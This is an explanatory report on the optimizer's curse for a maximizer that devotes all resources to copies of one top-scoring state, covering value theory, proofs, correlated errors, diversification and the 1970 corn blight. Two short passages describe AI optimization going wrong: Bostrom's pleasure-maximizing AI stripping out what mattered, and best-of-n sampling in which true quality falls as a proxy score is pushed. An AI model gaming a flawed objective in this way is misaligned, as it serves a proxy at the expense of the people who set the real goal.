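# The optimizer's curse when one top-scoring state is copied everywhere

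## Why a maximizer would copy a single state

In statistics and decision theory, the optimizer's curse is the tendency of the highest-scoring option in a set to be worth less than its score, even when every score is an unbiased estimate of the option's worth. For example, an employer who always hires the candidate who interviewed best will find that new hires are, on average, slightly worse than expected.

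This report concerns an extreme case from value theory, the philosophical study of what is good and how good it is. Someone controls a large, fixed stock of resources and wants to get as much total value from it as possible. They look for the use with the most value per unit of resources, then devote everything to copies of it. If their estimates are imperfect, the optimizer's curse applies to their choice, and the same mistake affects every copy.

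A *state* is a repeatable way of using resources, such as one kind of experience, life or mind. The resources could be energy, matter or computing time. A state's *value per unit*, μ, is the value it actually yields for each unit of resources. Its *score*, V, is an estimate of μ, so V equals μ plus an error. *Replication* means giving all the resources to copies of one state, and a *spread allocation* divides them among several different states.

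The state with the most value per unit of resources can differ from the state that is best on its own. Suppose one kind of life has a value of 100 and uses ten units of resources, while another has a value of 30 and uses two. The first life is far better to live, but it yields 10 per unit, compared with 15 for the second. With 1,000 units, a maximizer could create a hundred lives of the first kind, for a total value of 10,000, or five hundred of the second, for a total of 15,000.

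### The all-in solution

Let there be n states and a stock of R units, and let xᵢ be the number of units that go to state i. The amounts cannot be negative, and they must add up to R. If value simply adds up, the total is

W = x₁μ₁ + x₂μ₂ + … + xₙμₙ.

Let μ* be the largest of the μ's. Replacing every μᵢ in the sum with μ* cannot lower the sum, so W is at most (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)μ* = Rμ*. Giving all R units to the state with value μ* reaches this bound, and spending any unit on a worse state leaves the total below it, so the best allocation puts everything into the single best state.

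With 1,000 units and three states worth 10, 14 and 15 per unit, an equal split yields 13,000, while giving every unit to the top state yields 15,000. The size of the lead doesn't affect the maximizer's allocation, so a runner-up worth 14.999 would still get nothing.

In the sum above, μ stays constant, so the ten-billionth copy of a state adds as much as the first. The argument for copying a single state depends on this assumption. Household goods don't behave this way, since a fifth loaf of bread is worth less to a family than the first. But William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse defend something close to the assumption in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to make the long-term future go well. They call a moral view *linear* if the most value anyone could get from a stock of resources grows in proportion to the stock. On such a view,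 they argue, each parcel of resources contributes to the value of the world independently of the others, at least once the parcels are large enough. They accept that most goods show diminishing returns at familiar scales, but reply that those returns concern how useful a good is for producing something else, whereas the linear claim is about what is ultimately valuable.

From this independence, MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that some single "value-efficient" arrangement must exist, and that a best possible outcome recreates it as many times as possible. If two arrangements tied exactly, the maximizer could mix them, but they think a tie is unlikely. They leave the size of the arrangement open. It might be a planet with an epoch of history on it, or a brief, simple moment of bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube. If it were a planet, each copy could contain a great deal of variety.

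Capping value does not remove the all-in solution. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a family of bounded views on which the value of an outcome is f(total wellbeing), where f always rises but never passes some limit. Because f always rises, the allocation with the largest total wellbeing also has the largest value. The hundredth galaxy of copies may add almost nothing on such a view, but it still adds more than a galaxy of anything else would. This holds when the maximizer knows the μ's, but if it is uncertain about them, the shape of f can affect the choice.

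### Hedonium, valorium and monoculture

Several writers on the long-term future have described a maximizer copying a single state everywhere, usually with some distaste. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. Such a mind might spend the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience". He argues that the human appetite for steady novelty is a quirk of evolution, and that most possible maximizers would explore only as much as was efficient, then keep exploiting the best option they had found, which need not be the best there is.

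The usual name for the repeated material is *hedonium*, which means resources arranged to produce as much pleasurable experience as possible. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Hedonium*, Carl Shulman introduced the term in a 2012 essay on whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. A related word, *utilitronium*, sometimes means the same thing and sometimes refers to resources arranged to produce whatever one considers valuable, such as satisfied preferences.

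In a passage reproduced on Pablo Stafforini's page *Hedonium*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how an AI with pleasure as its only final goal might make hedonium. To save resources, the AI leaves out every mental faculty that pleasure does not require and takes any computational shortcut that preserves pleasure as the AI defines it. It might end up simulating little more than reward circuitry. If its definition is slightly wrong, the AI may remove something that mattered and then fill the universe with what is left.

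The term "hedonium" presupposes that pleasure is what counts. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses a more neutral word, *valorium*, for whatever good produces the most moral value per unit of resources, if any such good exists. If classical hedonism is true, valorium might be the computational substrate that generates the most pleasurable experience per joule, but under another theory it would be something else. The essay introduces the word while examining whether the best use of resources is vastly better than nearly all the likely alternatives, and it takes no position on whether that is so. A maximizer would put all its resources into the top-scoring state even without such a gap, as the example with a runner-up at 14.999 shows.

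Valorium here means the state with the largest μ, which is best by definition, so copying it can't be a mistake. But nobody can select a state by its μ. A maximizer has only the scores to go on, so it copies the state with the largest V.

MacAskill states the outcome most formally in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft that came out of joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He lists the *Monoculture Recommendation* among four implications of total utilitarianism that he finds very hard to accept. It is roughly the claim that, given fixed resources for creating lives, no population is better than one made up entirely of exact replicas of a small number of beings. In practice, he expects essentially one kind of being.

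He also shows that the preference for sameness does not depend on adding up value. He starts with a world he calls Variety, where a vast number of people lead excellent and very different lives, some slightly better than others. Raising everyone to the level of the best-off person makes this world better by the Pareto principle, on which a change that helps some people and hurts nobody is an improvement. Replacing all these people with copies of the best-off one then leaves the number of people at each level of welfare unchanged, so by Anonymity, the principle that only those numbers matter, the new world is exactly as good. Homogeneity, the world of copies, is therefore better than Variety. According to Forethought's newsletter summary of the draft, average utilitarianism and even egalitarian views also favour Homogeneity, since a world of copies is perfectly equal.

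However, this argument compares two populations of the same size, so it does not show how to use a fixed stock of resources. An average utilitarian would copy the life worth 100 in the earlier example, however many resources it required. Choosing the state with the most value per unit of resources requires maximizing the sum of value instead.

MacAskill thinks that digital minds, if they are possible, would make copying a single state a real option rather than just a puzzle. A civilisation could search across designs for minds that are unusually efficient at producing welfare, then copy and rerun the winning process perfectly, in enormous numbers. Human institutions have never had that choice, and their attempts to enforce uniformity have tended to make people worse off. Perfect copying adds no new errors, but it doesn't remove errors made when the search ranked the designs.

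### Three complaints

Some people may dislike this future because they think variety is good in itself, others because they think variety is useful, and others because the maximizer may have chosen the wrong state to copy.

MacAskill himself objects to a monoculture because he thinks variety is good in itself. He asks the reader to imagine a moment of love or insight more wonderful than anything people have yet experienced, but very slightly less good than another moment that the same resources could produce. In a monoculture the first moment never occurs, which feels to him like a tremendous loss. He adds that most people offered an extraordinarily long life would not choose to spend it repeating one perfect experience, even if they were guaranteed never to feel bored. He proposes a theory of value on which near-duplicates add less and less.

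Many people don't feel that Variety is better than Homogeneity, as MacAskill acknowledges in *The Saturation View: some responses* (2026). He reports Elliott Thornley's objection that moving from Homogeneity to Variety requires making some particular person's life worse and makes nobody's life better. MacAskill answers that the claim was always about the pattern of value in the world, and that a strict ban on such claims would also rule out any value in art or nature beyond what people get from them. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion of *The Saturation View* suspects double counting. If boredom and lack of novelty make lives worse, the welfare figures in the thought experiment already include that harm, and a reader who marks Homogeneity down again counts it twice. That seems a fair account of some people's reaction, but it is a weaker objection to the example of the long life, where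 MacAskill stipulates that there is no boredom and still expects most people to want a mixture.

The objection that variety is useful is compatible with the additive objective. Different kinds of lives may support exploration and learning, and so lead to better lives later. *The Reified Referent*, a critical reply to MacAskill, allows that variety could have this instrumental value. What each state adds to the sum would then depend on which others exist, and the proof above would no longer apply, because it treats each μ as a fixed number. But if variety helps only by improving the search, it stops being useful when the search ends, so Yudkowsky's maximizer can explore for as long as that helps and then start copying.

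MacAskill considers one way the top-scoring state could be a mistake. We do not know what has value, so perhaps we should hedge, since a diverse future is more likely to contain at least some of what is good. He raises this as a rival explanation of the intuition in favour of variety. He agrees that hedging is sometimes right, but Homogeneity still seems worse to him after allowing for it.

Uncertainty about the correct theory of value is only one way to pick the wrong state. People who agree that only pleasure matters could still misjudge how much of it a given design produces per joule. Because of these measurement errors, the top-scoring state would owe its rank partly to its real value and partly to luck.

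To separate this complaint from MacAskill's, suppose an infallible oracle tells the maximizer the true μ of every state. Someone who thinks variety is good in itself will object to the resulting monoculture as strongly as before, while someone who worried only about a mistaken choice will no longer object. Without the oracle, a person whom Thornley persuades that nothing is wrong with a universe of identical lives still has to choose which life to copy, using scores that may be wrong.

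The remaining questions are how far the winner's score is likely to exceed its true value, and whether the answer gives the maximizer any reason to spread resources over several states instead of copying one. A large overestimate is not enough to justify spreading. Suppose the winning state scores 80 per unit but is really worth 65, and every other state is worth 60. A maximizer that copies the winner will get much less than it expected, but it would have got even less by spreading.

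## Why the highest score is too high

James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They were writing about decision analysts, who estimate what each of a client's options is worth and recommend the one with the highest estimate. They suggested that the curse may be one reason executives are sceptical of such recommendations.

In their set-up, n options have true values μ₁ to μₙ. A true value is the expected value that analysts would arrive at if they had unlimited time, money and computing power. In reality they have a limited budget, perhaps $50,000 for a consulting study, and the study produces the scores V₁ to Vₙ. The scores are unbiased:

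E[Vᵢ | μ₁, …, μₙ] = μᵢ for every i.

For any given list of true values, each score is right on average over all the errors the study might make. The client then takes the option with the highest score. Smith and Winkler show that the *postdecision surprise*, the value the client actually gets from that option minus its score, is negative on average. The overestimate is the same quantity with the sign reversed, so it is positive on average.

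The highest score is too high on average, even though every score is unbiased, because the client sees all the scores and then picks the largest. If someone picked an option before seeing any scores, say the third on the list, its value would match its score on average.

### The proof

Let b be the state that is truly best and w the winner, meaning the state with the highest score. Which state is b depends only on the true values, while which state is w depends on the scores, and so on the errors. The overestimate is V(w) − μ(w), and it splits into three parts:

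V(w) − μ(w) = [V(b) − μ(b)] + [V(w) − V(b)] + [μ(b) − μ(w)].

To check this, note that V(b) and μ(b) cancel on the right-hand side.

- V(b) − μ(b) is the error in the best state's score. It averages zero, because scores are unbiased and the errors have no influence on which state is b.
- V(w) − V(b) is the winner's lead over the best state's score. It can't be negative, because w has the highest score.
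- μ(b) − μ(w) is the regret, the value lost by choosing w instead of b. It can't be negative either, because b is the best state.

So the expected overestimate is the sum of two quantities that are never negative. Yakov Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) give the same argument as a pair of inequalities and reproduce Smith and Winkler's main examples.

The expected overestimate is strictly positive whenever there is some chance that another state outscores b. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that explains the proof, describes this condition as a chance of making the wrong choice. That is correct when one state is better than all the others. If several states tie for best, none of them is a wrong choice, but the overestimate is still positive because they can outscore one another.

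The proof doesn't require normal errors, independent errors or errors of equal size. It only uses unbiasedness once, for the best state's score.

Jensen's inequality gives a shorter argument. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) applies it to the mirror-image problem of minimizing a cost. For a maximum, the inequality implies that the average of the highest score is at least as large as the highest of the average scores. The average scores are the true values, so the winning score is on average at least μ(b), the value of the best state available, which the maximizer may not have found.

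### How the overestimate grows with the search

The simplest case is one where all the states have the same true value. The winner's score is then that value plus the largest of n errors, so the expected overestimate is the expected maximum of n random errors. For normal errors this has no simple formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* tabulates it:

| Number of states | Expected overestimate, in error standard deviations | √(2 ln n) |
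|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 10 billion | 6.45 | 6.79 |

The last column is a common approximation for large n. The chance that a normal error exceeds k standard deviations shrinks roughly like e^(−k²/2), so about n·e^(−k²/2) of n errors will be larger than that. This number falls to one when k = √(2 ln n), so the largest error should be near √(2 ln n) standard deviations.

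The approximation improves slowly. At n = 4,096, *Asymptotic Estimation of the Maximum of n Normal Random Variables* reports a simulated value of 3.63, compared with 4.08 from the formula. But the formula is never too low. Let M be the largest of n standard normal errors and t any positive number. Then

e^(t·E[M]) ≤ E[e^(tM)] ≤ n·e^(t²/2).

The left-hand inequality is Jensen's again. The right-hand one holds because e^(tM) is one of the n terms e^(t × error), so it can't exceed their sum, and each term has mean e^(t²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives E[M] ≤ (ln n)/t + t/2. The right side is smallest at t = √(2 ln n), where it equals √(2 ln n).

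Suppose a civilisation scores ten billion designs for minds. Unknown to it, every design is worth exactly 50 per unit, and its scoring errors have a standard deviation of 10. The top design will score about 114.5 on average, more than twice its true value. With only a hundred designs, the top score would average about 75. Scoring a hundred million times as many designs makes the overestimate only about 2.6 times as large.

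The size of the errors matters much more. Halving their standard deviation would halve the overestimate, which is about as much as the civilisation would gain by cutting its search from ten billion designs to a thousand. (This is for normal errors. With heavier-tailed errors, the overestimate can grow much faster.)

### When some states really are better

Smith and Winkler describe equal true values as in a sense the worst case. If one state is much better than the others, it will nearly always get the highest score, and its score is unbiased. They simulated three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and +Δ, and errors with a standard deviation of 1, to see how quickly the overestimate falls as Δ grows.

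The figures in the 2006 paper were wrong. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants alerted the authors, who traced the problem to their simulation model and published a *Correction to* the paper in 2007. Some of the figures are:

| Separation Δ | Overestimate, 2006 paper | Overestimate, corrected | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
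| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The old figures contradict the proof above. At a separation of 1.0, the client chooses a worse option 27% of the time and loses at least 1.0 each time, so the expected regret is at least 0.27. The expected overestimate equals the regret plus the winner's average lead in score, so it must also be at least 0.27, but the paper's figure was 0.22.

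Real differences between states reduce the overestimate, but by much less than the original figures implied. When the options are one error standard deviation apart, the corrected overestimate is still nearly two thirds of its maximum, compared with about a quarter in the original figures. The old figures are still in circulation, and Ben-Haim reproduces them in the 2019 notes.

### The hundred-state example

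A maximizer is more likely to face many middling states and a few very good ones than identical states or three evenly spaced ones. Suppose 100 states have true values that are normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. The errors are also normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and are independent of each other and of the true values.

Each score is the sum of a true value and an error. The variances add, so the scores have mean 50 and standard deviation √(100 + 100), or about 14.1. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.508 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages about 85.5.

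The winner scored 35.5 points above the mean through some combination of high true value and lucky error. True values and errors vary by the same amount in this example, so on average each contributes half of those points, or about 17.7. The winner's true value is therefore about 67.7, and its score overestimates that value by about 17.7 points.

Mikhail Arbuzov's *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives a formula that covers other mixtures of real differences and error. Let λ be the share of the scores' variance that comes from real differences, and m the expected maximum of n standard normals. The expected overestimate is √(1 − λ) × m times the standard deviation of the error. Here λ is one half, so the overestimate is √0.5 × 2.508 × 10, which is again 17.7. When all the true values are equal, λ is zero.

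The best state available has a true value of about 75.1, the expected maximum of the 100 true values. By copying the winner, the maximizer gives up about 7.3 per unit relative to that state. The table shows what happens when it draws fewer or more states from the same population (rounding accounts for small mismatches):

| States searched | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Overestimate | Best true value available | Regret |
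|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71.8 | 60.9 | 10.9 | 65.4 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 85.5 | 67.7 | 17.7 | 75.1 | 7.3 |
| 10 billion | 141.2 | 95.6 | 45.6 | 114.5 | 18.9 |

Searching more states makes the overestimate larger, but it also finds a better state. The winner of the ten-billion-state search has a score of 141.2 and a true value of 95.6.

### Overestimate and regret

The overestimate is the error in the maximizer's forecast, whereas regret is how much better the maximizer could have done. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the terminology varies. Smith and Winkler call the average overestimate "expected disappointment", while Ben-Haim calls the overestimate "regret".

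In the civilisation with ten billion identical designs, the overestimate was 64.5 but the regret was zero, because no other design would have been any better. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that in general the curse makes the naive forecast of how the optimizer's decisions will turn out too optimistic, but doesn't mean the decisions are bad.

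The overestimate can also be eliminated without reducing the regret. Suppose the maximizer in the hundred-state example picks its winner and then scores that state again, with an independent error. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that the new score is unbiased, because its error played no part in the choice. The new score will average 67.7, and the maximizer will know roughly what to expect. But if it keeps the winner, it still gets 7.3 less than the best state would give. Subtracting 17.7 from every score has the same result.

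With unbiased scores, the expected regret can't exceed the expected overestimate, because the overestimate is on average the regret plus the winner's lead over the best state's score, and that lead is never negative. In the hundred-state example, the expected overestimate of 17.7 is 7.3 of regret plus 10.4 of lead. A better choice would have gained only the 7.3, and making that choice would take better information. Without any scores, the maximizer would have to pick at random and would get 50 on average instead of 67.7.

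### The winner's curse and other relatives

Oil companies faced a version of this problem decades before Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse. In 1971 three engineers at Atlantic Richfield, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, argued that a company bidding for drilling rights tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. Its estimates could be right on average across all the tracts it bids for and still be too high for the ones it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* quotes their hypothesis and develops a model that supports it more generally. Richard Thaler (1988) credits the three engineers with the first discussion of what economists call the winner's curse.

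In the standard winner's curse, many bidders estimate the value of one object that is worth the same to all of them, while in the optimizer's curse, one judge estimates the values of many objects. Arbuzov treats both as cases of taking a maximum. The auction is mathematically the same as an optimizer's curse in which all the objects have equal true values, because the bidders' estimates differ only because of error.

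The consequences are different in an auction, because a bidder who overestimates an item's value may overpay for it. Arbuzov reports that in classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01. A bidder can avoid overpaying by bidding less than its estimate. A maximizer choosing a state has no rivals and pays no price that depends on the score, and lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change which state it chooses.

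Work on investment projects came closer to the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* cites a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for capital projects. As Rasmusen (1992) describes it, Brown noticed that the estimates for projects a firm adopts will look overoptimistic because the firm doesn't adopt projects with low estimates. Smith and Winkler also drew on Harrison and March's "Decision making and postdecision surprises" (1984) for the idea of measuring the surprise after a decision. A year after their paper, Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu published a related result about decision trees, which they had reached independently. They found that picking the better-looking option at many separate points inflates the estimated value of the whole tree.

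Regression to the mean is the tendency of extreme scores to be further from the average than the true values behind them. It explains the size of the overestimate in the hundred-state example, but it affects both ends of the ranking. According to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), the highest and lowest of 100 normal draws are on average 5.015 standard deviations apart, so the scores span about 71 points and the true values only about 50. The lowest-scoring state scores about 14.5, but its true value is about 32.3.

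Regression to the mean applies even when states don't compete. If the maximizer looked at only one random state from this population and it scored 85.5, that state would also be worth about 67.7 on average. A winner's score can also be too low. With three states instead of a hundred, all of them score below 50 in one search out of eight, and in those searches the winner is worth more than its score on average. The optimizer's curse is a claim about the average over all searches. It holds for any fixed list of true values, whether or not they come from a population with a mean to regress to.

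Goodhart's law, as usually stated, is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. One form, *regressional* Goodhart, is essentially the optimizer's curse, in which selecting for a high score also selects for a high error. But the law also covers failures where aiming at the measure changes how it relates to the goal, such as when a school teaches to the test until the results no longer reflect what pupils know.

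In the hundred-state example, the winner's true value keeps rising as the search grows. But Arbuzov cites experiments in which people sampled many outputs from a language model and kept the one with the highest automatic score. As they sampled more, the quality of the chosen outputs, judged by a more trusted measure, rose at first and then fell. Normal errors like those in the hundred-state example can't produce that fall.

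### Errors that states share

The numerical examples so far assume that each state's error is independent of the others. Smith and Winkler point out that this is often unrealistic. For example, several plans for developing an oil field may all depend on one estimate of how much oil is there, and if that estimate is too high, every plan will look too good.

They illustrate the effect with two options of equal value whose scores are equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. Say both are worth 50 and the amount is 10. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one score is 60 and a 25% chance that both are 40, so the top score averages 55, an overestimate of 5. If the errors always go in the same direction, the top score is 60 half the time and 40 the other half, so the average overestimate is zero. If they always go in opposite directions, one option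 always scores 60, so the overestimate is always 10.

The same reasoning applies to larger searches. Suppose every score contains one error common to all the states plus a separate error of its own. The common error shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which state wins, and it averages zero. The expected overestimate therefore comes only from the separate errors. If the total errors have standard deviation σ and any two of them have correlation ρ, the separate errors have standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ). With equal true values, a correlation of 0.75 thus halves the expected overestimate.

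The reduction is larger in the hundred-state example, where true values vary. With the same error standard deviation of 10 but a correlation of 0.75, the overestimate falls from 17.7 to about 5.6. Regret falls from 7.3 to about 2.6 because the ranking is much more accurate.

This depends on the common error affecting every state equally. Arbuzov makes the same point about panels that rank AI models, where a bias can change the winner only if it affects some models' scores more than others. Similarly, a faulty assumption that inflates the scores of only one family of states can determine which family the winner comes from.

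An error that is the same for every state cancels out over many separate searches, but a maximizer that searches once and then commits all its resources is left with the error from that one search. At a correlation of 0.75, this shared error has a standard deviation of about 8.7 points, and scoring more states does not reduce it.

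## What copying does to the error

A maximizer that makes a million copies of the winning state makes the same error about every copy. It estimated the state's value per unit once, and all the copies are worth the same amount, so if the score is ten points too high for one copy, the total is ten million points too high. By contrast, an insurer can misjudge almost every customer a little and still forecast its total claims closely, because some customers cost more than expected and others cost less, and with enough customers the differences nearly cancel.

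### One error in every copy

Suppose the maximizer gives all R units to the winner, w. It forecasts a total of R × V(w) and gets R × μ(w), so the total overestimate is

R × [V(w) − μ(w)].

Suppose a state's score has an error with standard deviation σ, and the state is copied into R units. If each unit had its own independent error, as in the insurer's case, the variances would add up to Rσ², and the total error would have a standard deviation of σ√R. Because every copy has the same error, the standard deviation of the total is σR instead. For a million units and σ = 10, that is 10 million rather than 10,000. The average error per unit has a standard deviation of 10, the same as before copying, whereas independent errors would reduce it to 0.01.

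The expected overestimate also grows in proportion to R. In the hundred-state example, the overestimate is 17.7 per unit, so a maximizer with 1,000 units forecasts about 85,500 and gets about 67,700 on average. With a million units, the maximizer would fall about 17.7 million short of its forecast. In both cases it gets about four fifths of what it forecast.

A maximizer that lowers its forecast by 17.7 per unit still won't know exactly what its winner is worth. Let s² be the variance that remains in a state's value per unit after the maximizer accounts for the state's score. In the hundred-state example, s² is 50, half the variance of the true values, because the noise in the scores has the same variance as the true values. So s is about 7.07, and 1,000 units of the winner have an expected total value of 67,700, with a standard deviation of about 7,070.

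Differences between the copies would matter much less. If each of 1,000 one-unit copies came out a little better or worse than the design, independently and with a standard deviation of 5, these differences would give the total a standard deviation of only about 158. Combining them with the uncertainty about the design would raise the overall standard deviation from 7,071 to 7,073. The perfect copying of digital minds that Forethought describes would only bring it back down to 7,071.

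### Dividing the resources among k states

Now suppose the maximizer divides its resources equally among k states, and the remaining uncertainty about each has variance s². The value per unit of the whole allocation is the average of the k true values:

(μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μₖ) / k.

If the uncertainties are independent, the variance of the sum is ks². Dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², so the variance per unit is

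s² / k.

Ten states would therefore cut the variance to a tenth and the standard deviation to just under a third.

If the uncertainties have correlation ρ, the covariance of each pair also counts. The sum has k variances, each equal to s², and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to ρs² (every pair appears twice). The variance per unit becomes

[ks² + k(k − 1)ρs²] / k² = s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

This is s²/k again when ρ = 0, and s² for every k when ρ = 1, as if the k states were copies of one state.

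These formulas describe how far the result may land from its expected value. They don't describe the expected overestimate, which dividing resources does not by itself reduce. Suppose two states in the hundred-state example both score 85.5. The maximizer should expect each to be worth about 67.7, so splitting resources equally between them lowers the variance but leaves the same expected overestimate as putting everything into either one.

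The runners-up have less inflated scores than the winner because their scores are lower. The top ten of 100 states score about 74.5 on average and are worth about 62.2, an overestimate of 12.2, compared with 17.7 for the winner. The tenth-ranked state scores about 68.5, roughly 9 points too high. A maximizer that gave equal shares to all 100 states would have an expected overestimate of zero, because it selects nothing, but it would get only 50 per unit.

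A spread allocation makes the forecast more accurate partly by using worse states, unless the states are equally good. In Smith and Winkler's case of three equal options, equal shares in all three would remove the whole expected overestimate without reducing the value obtained.

### All-in or top ten

In the hundred-state example, putting all 1,000 units into the winner gives an expected total of about 67,700. Dividing them equally among the top ten gives about 62,200, which is about 5,500, or 8%, lower.

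In return, the standard deviation falls from about 7,070 to about 2,240, assuming the uncertainties are independent. Suppose a poor result is one below 55 per unit, which is only slightly more than the 50 a random state would yield. If the scores are at their average values for their ranks, the winner's expected value is 1.80 standard deviations above 55, so the chance of a poor result is about 3.6%. For the top ten, the expected value is 3.23 of the smaller standard deviations above 55, and the chance is about 0.06%.

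That is a large reduction, from roughly one chance in 28 to one in 1,600. But the choice of 55 as the threshold favors the spread allocation. Spreading across the top ten lowers the chance of falling below any threshold under about 60 per unit, but raises it for higher thresholds. If the two allocations could be run side by side, the winner would yield more about 79% of the time.

### Why shared error sets a floor

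That comparison depended heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose instead that the remaining uncertainties have a correlation of 0.5, while each state's expected value and s² stay the same. For example, all the scores might depend on one estimate of how much energy a mind needs.

The variance per unit for ten states is then 50 × (0.5 + 0.05) = 27.5, and the standard deviation of the total is about 5,240 instead of 2,240. The chance of falling below 55 per unit rises to about 8.4%, more than twice the 3.6% for the winner alone. The maximizer still gives up 5,500 in expected value, and it is now also more likely to fall below this threshold.

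| States sharing 1,000 units | Expected total | Standard deviation, ρ = 0 | Chance below 55 per unit, ρ = 0 | Standard deviation, ρ = 0.5 | Chance below 55 per unit, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67,700 | 7,070 | 3.6% | 7,070 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 66,500 | 5,000 | 1.1% | 6,120 | 3.1% |
| 5 | 64,300 | 3,160 | 0.2% | 5,480 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 62,200 | 2,240 | 0.06% | 5,240 | 8.4% |
| 100 | 50,000 | 710 | nearly 100% | 5,020 | 84% |

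With a correlation of 0.5, a second state helps very slightly, and by the fifth the loss of expected value has outweighed the gain in safety. (The spread still protects against much worse results. Below about 46 per unit the top ten are safer than the winner, but the winner has only about a 0.13% chance of doing that badly.)

In the fifth column, the standard deviation falls quickly at first and then hardly at all, because it can't go below 5,000. The uncertainty about each state has a common part, with variance ρs², and a separate part, with variance (1 − ρ)s². The separate parts differ from state to state, so their average shrinks as the number of states grows. The common part is the same in every state, so averaging doesn't reduce it, just as it doesn't reduce any error across copies of one state. The variance per unit therefore never falls below ρs².

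Another way to express the floor is that k states give the same variance as k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ] independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, ten states are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and even a million are equivalent to fewer than two. Even a correlation of 0.1 limits the maximizer to the equivalent of ten independent states.

The same arithmetic applies to investors. In *Portfolio Selection* (1952), the economist Harry Markowitz considered a rule under which investors would divide their money among all the securities with the highest expected return. This was supposed to let them diversify without giving up expected return, because the law of large numbers would make their actual return almost equal to the expected one. Markowitz objected that the returns on different securities are too closely correlated for this to work: "Diversification cannot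 eliminate all variance." He also rejected the rule's assumption that one portfolio has both the highest expected return and the lowest variance. In the hundred-state example, too, the allocation with the highest expected return differs from the one with the lowest variance.

There can be a floor even when the correlations are unequal. *The Nobel Prize*, an account of Markowitz's ideas, explains that the risk of a portfolio with equal shares tends toward the average covariance of its securities as their number grows. Markowitz later called this the "law of the average covariance" in *Markowitz Revisited* (1976). He wrote that when holdings tend strongly to move together, the portfolio's returns will vary widely however many holdings it has.

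Because the average matters, the choice of states can be more important than their number. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, an introduction to the optimizer's curse for people who compare charities, the blogger titotal points out that similar projects often share sources of error. Suppose ten designs for minds come from one family, and the uncertainties about them have a correlation of 0.8. With s² = 50, dividing 1,000 units equally among them gives a standard deviation of about 6,400, compared with 5,000 for two uncorrelated designs from unrelated families.

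The correlation in these formulas is between the errors that remain after the maximizer has used the scores to correct its estimates, which can differ from the correlation between the errors in the scores. In the hundred-state example, the maximizer knows that true values average 50. If the 100 scores averaged 58, it could infer that nearly all of them were about eight points too high and correct for most of the shared error. It could not do this if it didn't know the average true value, since a high average score might then mean that the states really were good. The floor consists of the shared errors that this kind of check can't remove.

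### The 1970 corn blight

American corn growers once planted most of their land with a type of corn that had a hidden flaw. Hybrid corn seed comes from crossing two inbred lines, so seed companies have to stop the seed-bearing plants from pollinating themselves. They used to pay people to pull off the tassels, which produce the pollen. From the early 1960s, many instead used plants with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. Plants with this type of cytoplasm, the part of a cell outside the nucleus, produced no viable pollen, so they didn't need detasselling. According to Shike's *When the Corn Died*, it became more popular than other sources of male sterility because the sterility didn't break down in hot weather.

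Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem* reports that an estimated 85% to 90% of the US corn crop had Texas cytoplasm by 1970. That year race T, a new race of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight, spread north from Florida and reached Minnesota and Ontario by late August. Until then the disease had done little harm in the United States, but corn with Texas cytoplasm was unusually susceptible to race T.

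In July, forecasters expected an average yield of 83.1 bushels per acre. By December, the estimate of the actual harvest was 71.7, about 14% lower. Total production was about 700 million bushels, or 15%, below the original forecast of 4.8 billion. Bauer attributes the shortfall to blight combined with severe drought in some areas, so the cytoplasm did not cause all of it. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, similarly puts the loss from the epidemic at 15% of the crop, at a cost of $1.0 billion at the time.

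The number of plants offered no protection, because every plant with Texas cytoplasm carried the same weakness, just as every copy of a state carries the same error. Shike tells how Terry Williams, a young research scientist at the seed company Pioneer, gave his father enough seed to plant 15 acres in Indiana with a new hybrid that the company had not yet put into Texas cytoplasm. The crop was so clearly better that farmers drove over to ask what he had done differently.

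The case also illustrates shared error, because otherwise different hybrids had the same flaw. In the spring of 1970 the plant pathologist Art Hooker warned that American hybrids came from many different inbred lines but had "essentially uniform" cytoplasm. The National Academies' *Genetic Vulnerability and Crop Diversity* traces the epidemic to a single gene in the cytoplasm that caused both the male sterility and the susceptibility. The fungus multiplied on many varieties of maize because they all had that gene. A farmer who planted several hybrids with Texas cytoplasm had spread the risks from their other genes, but not the risk from this one.

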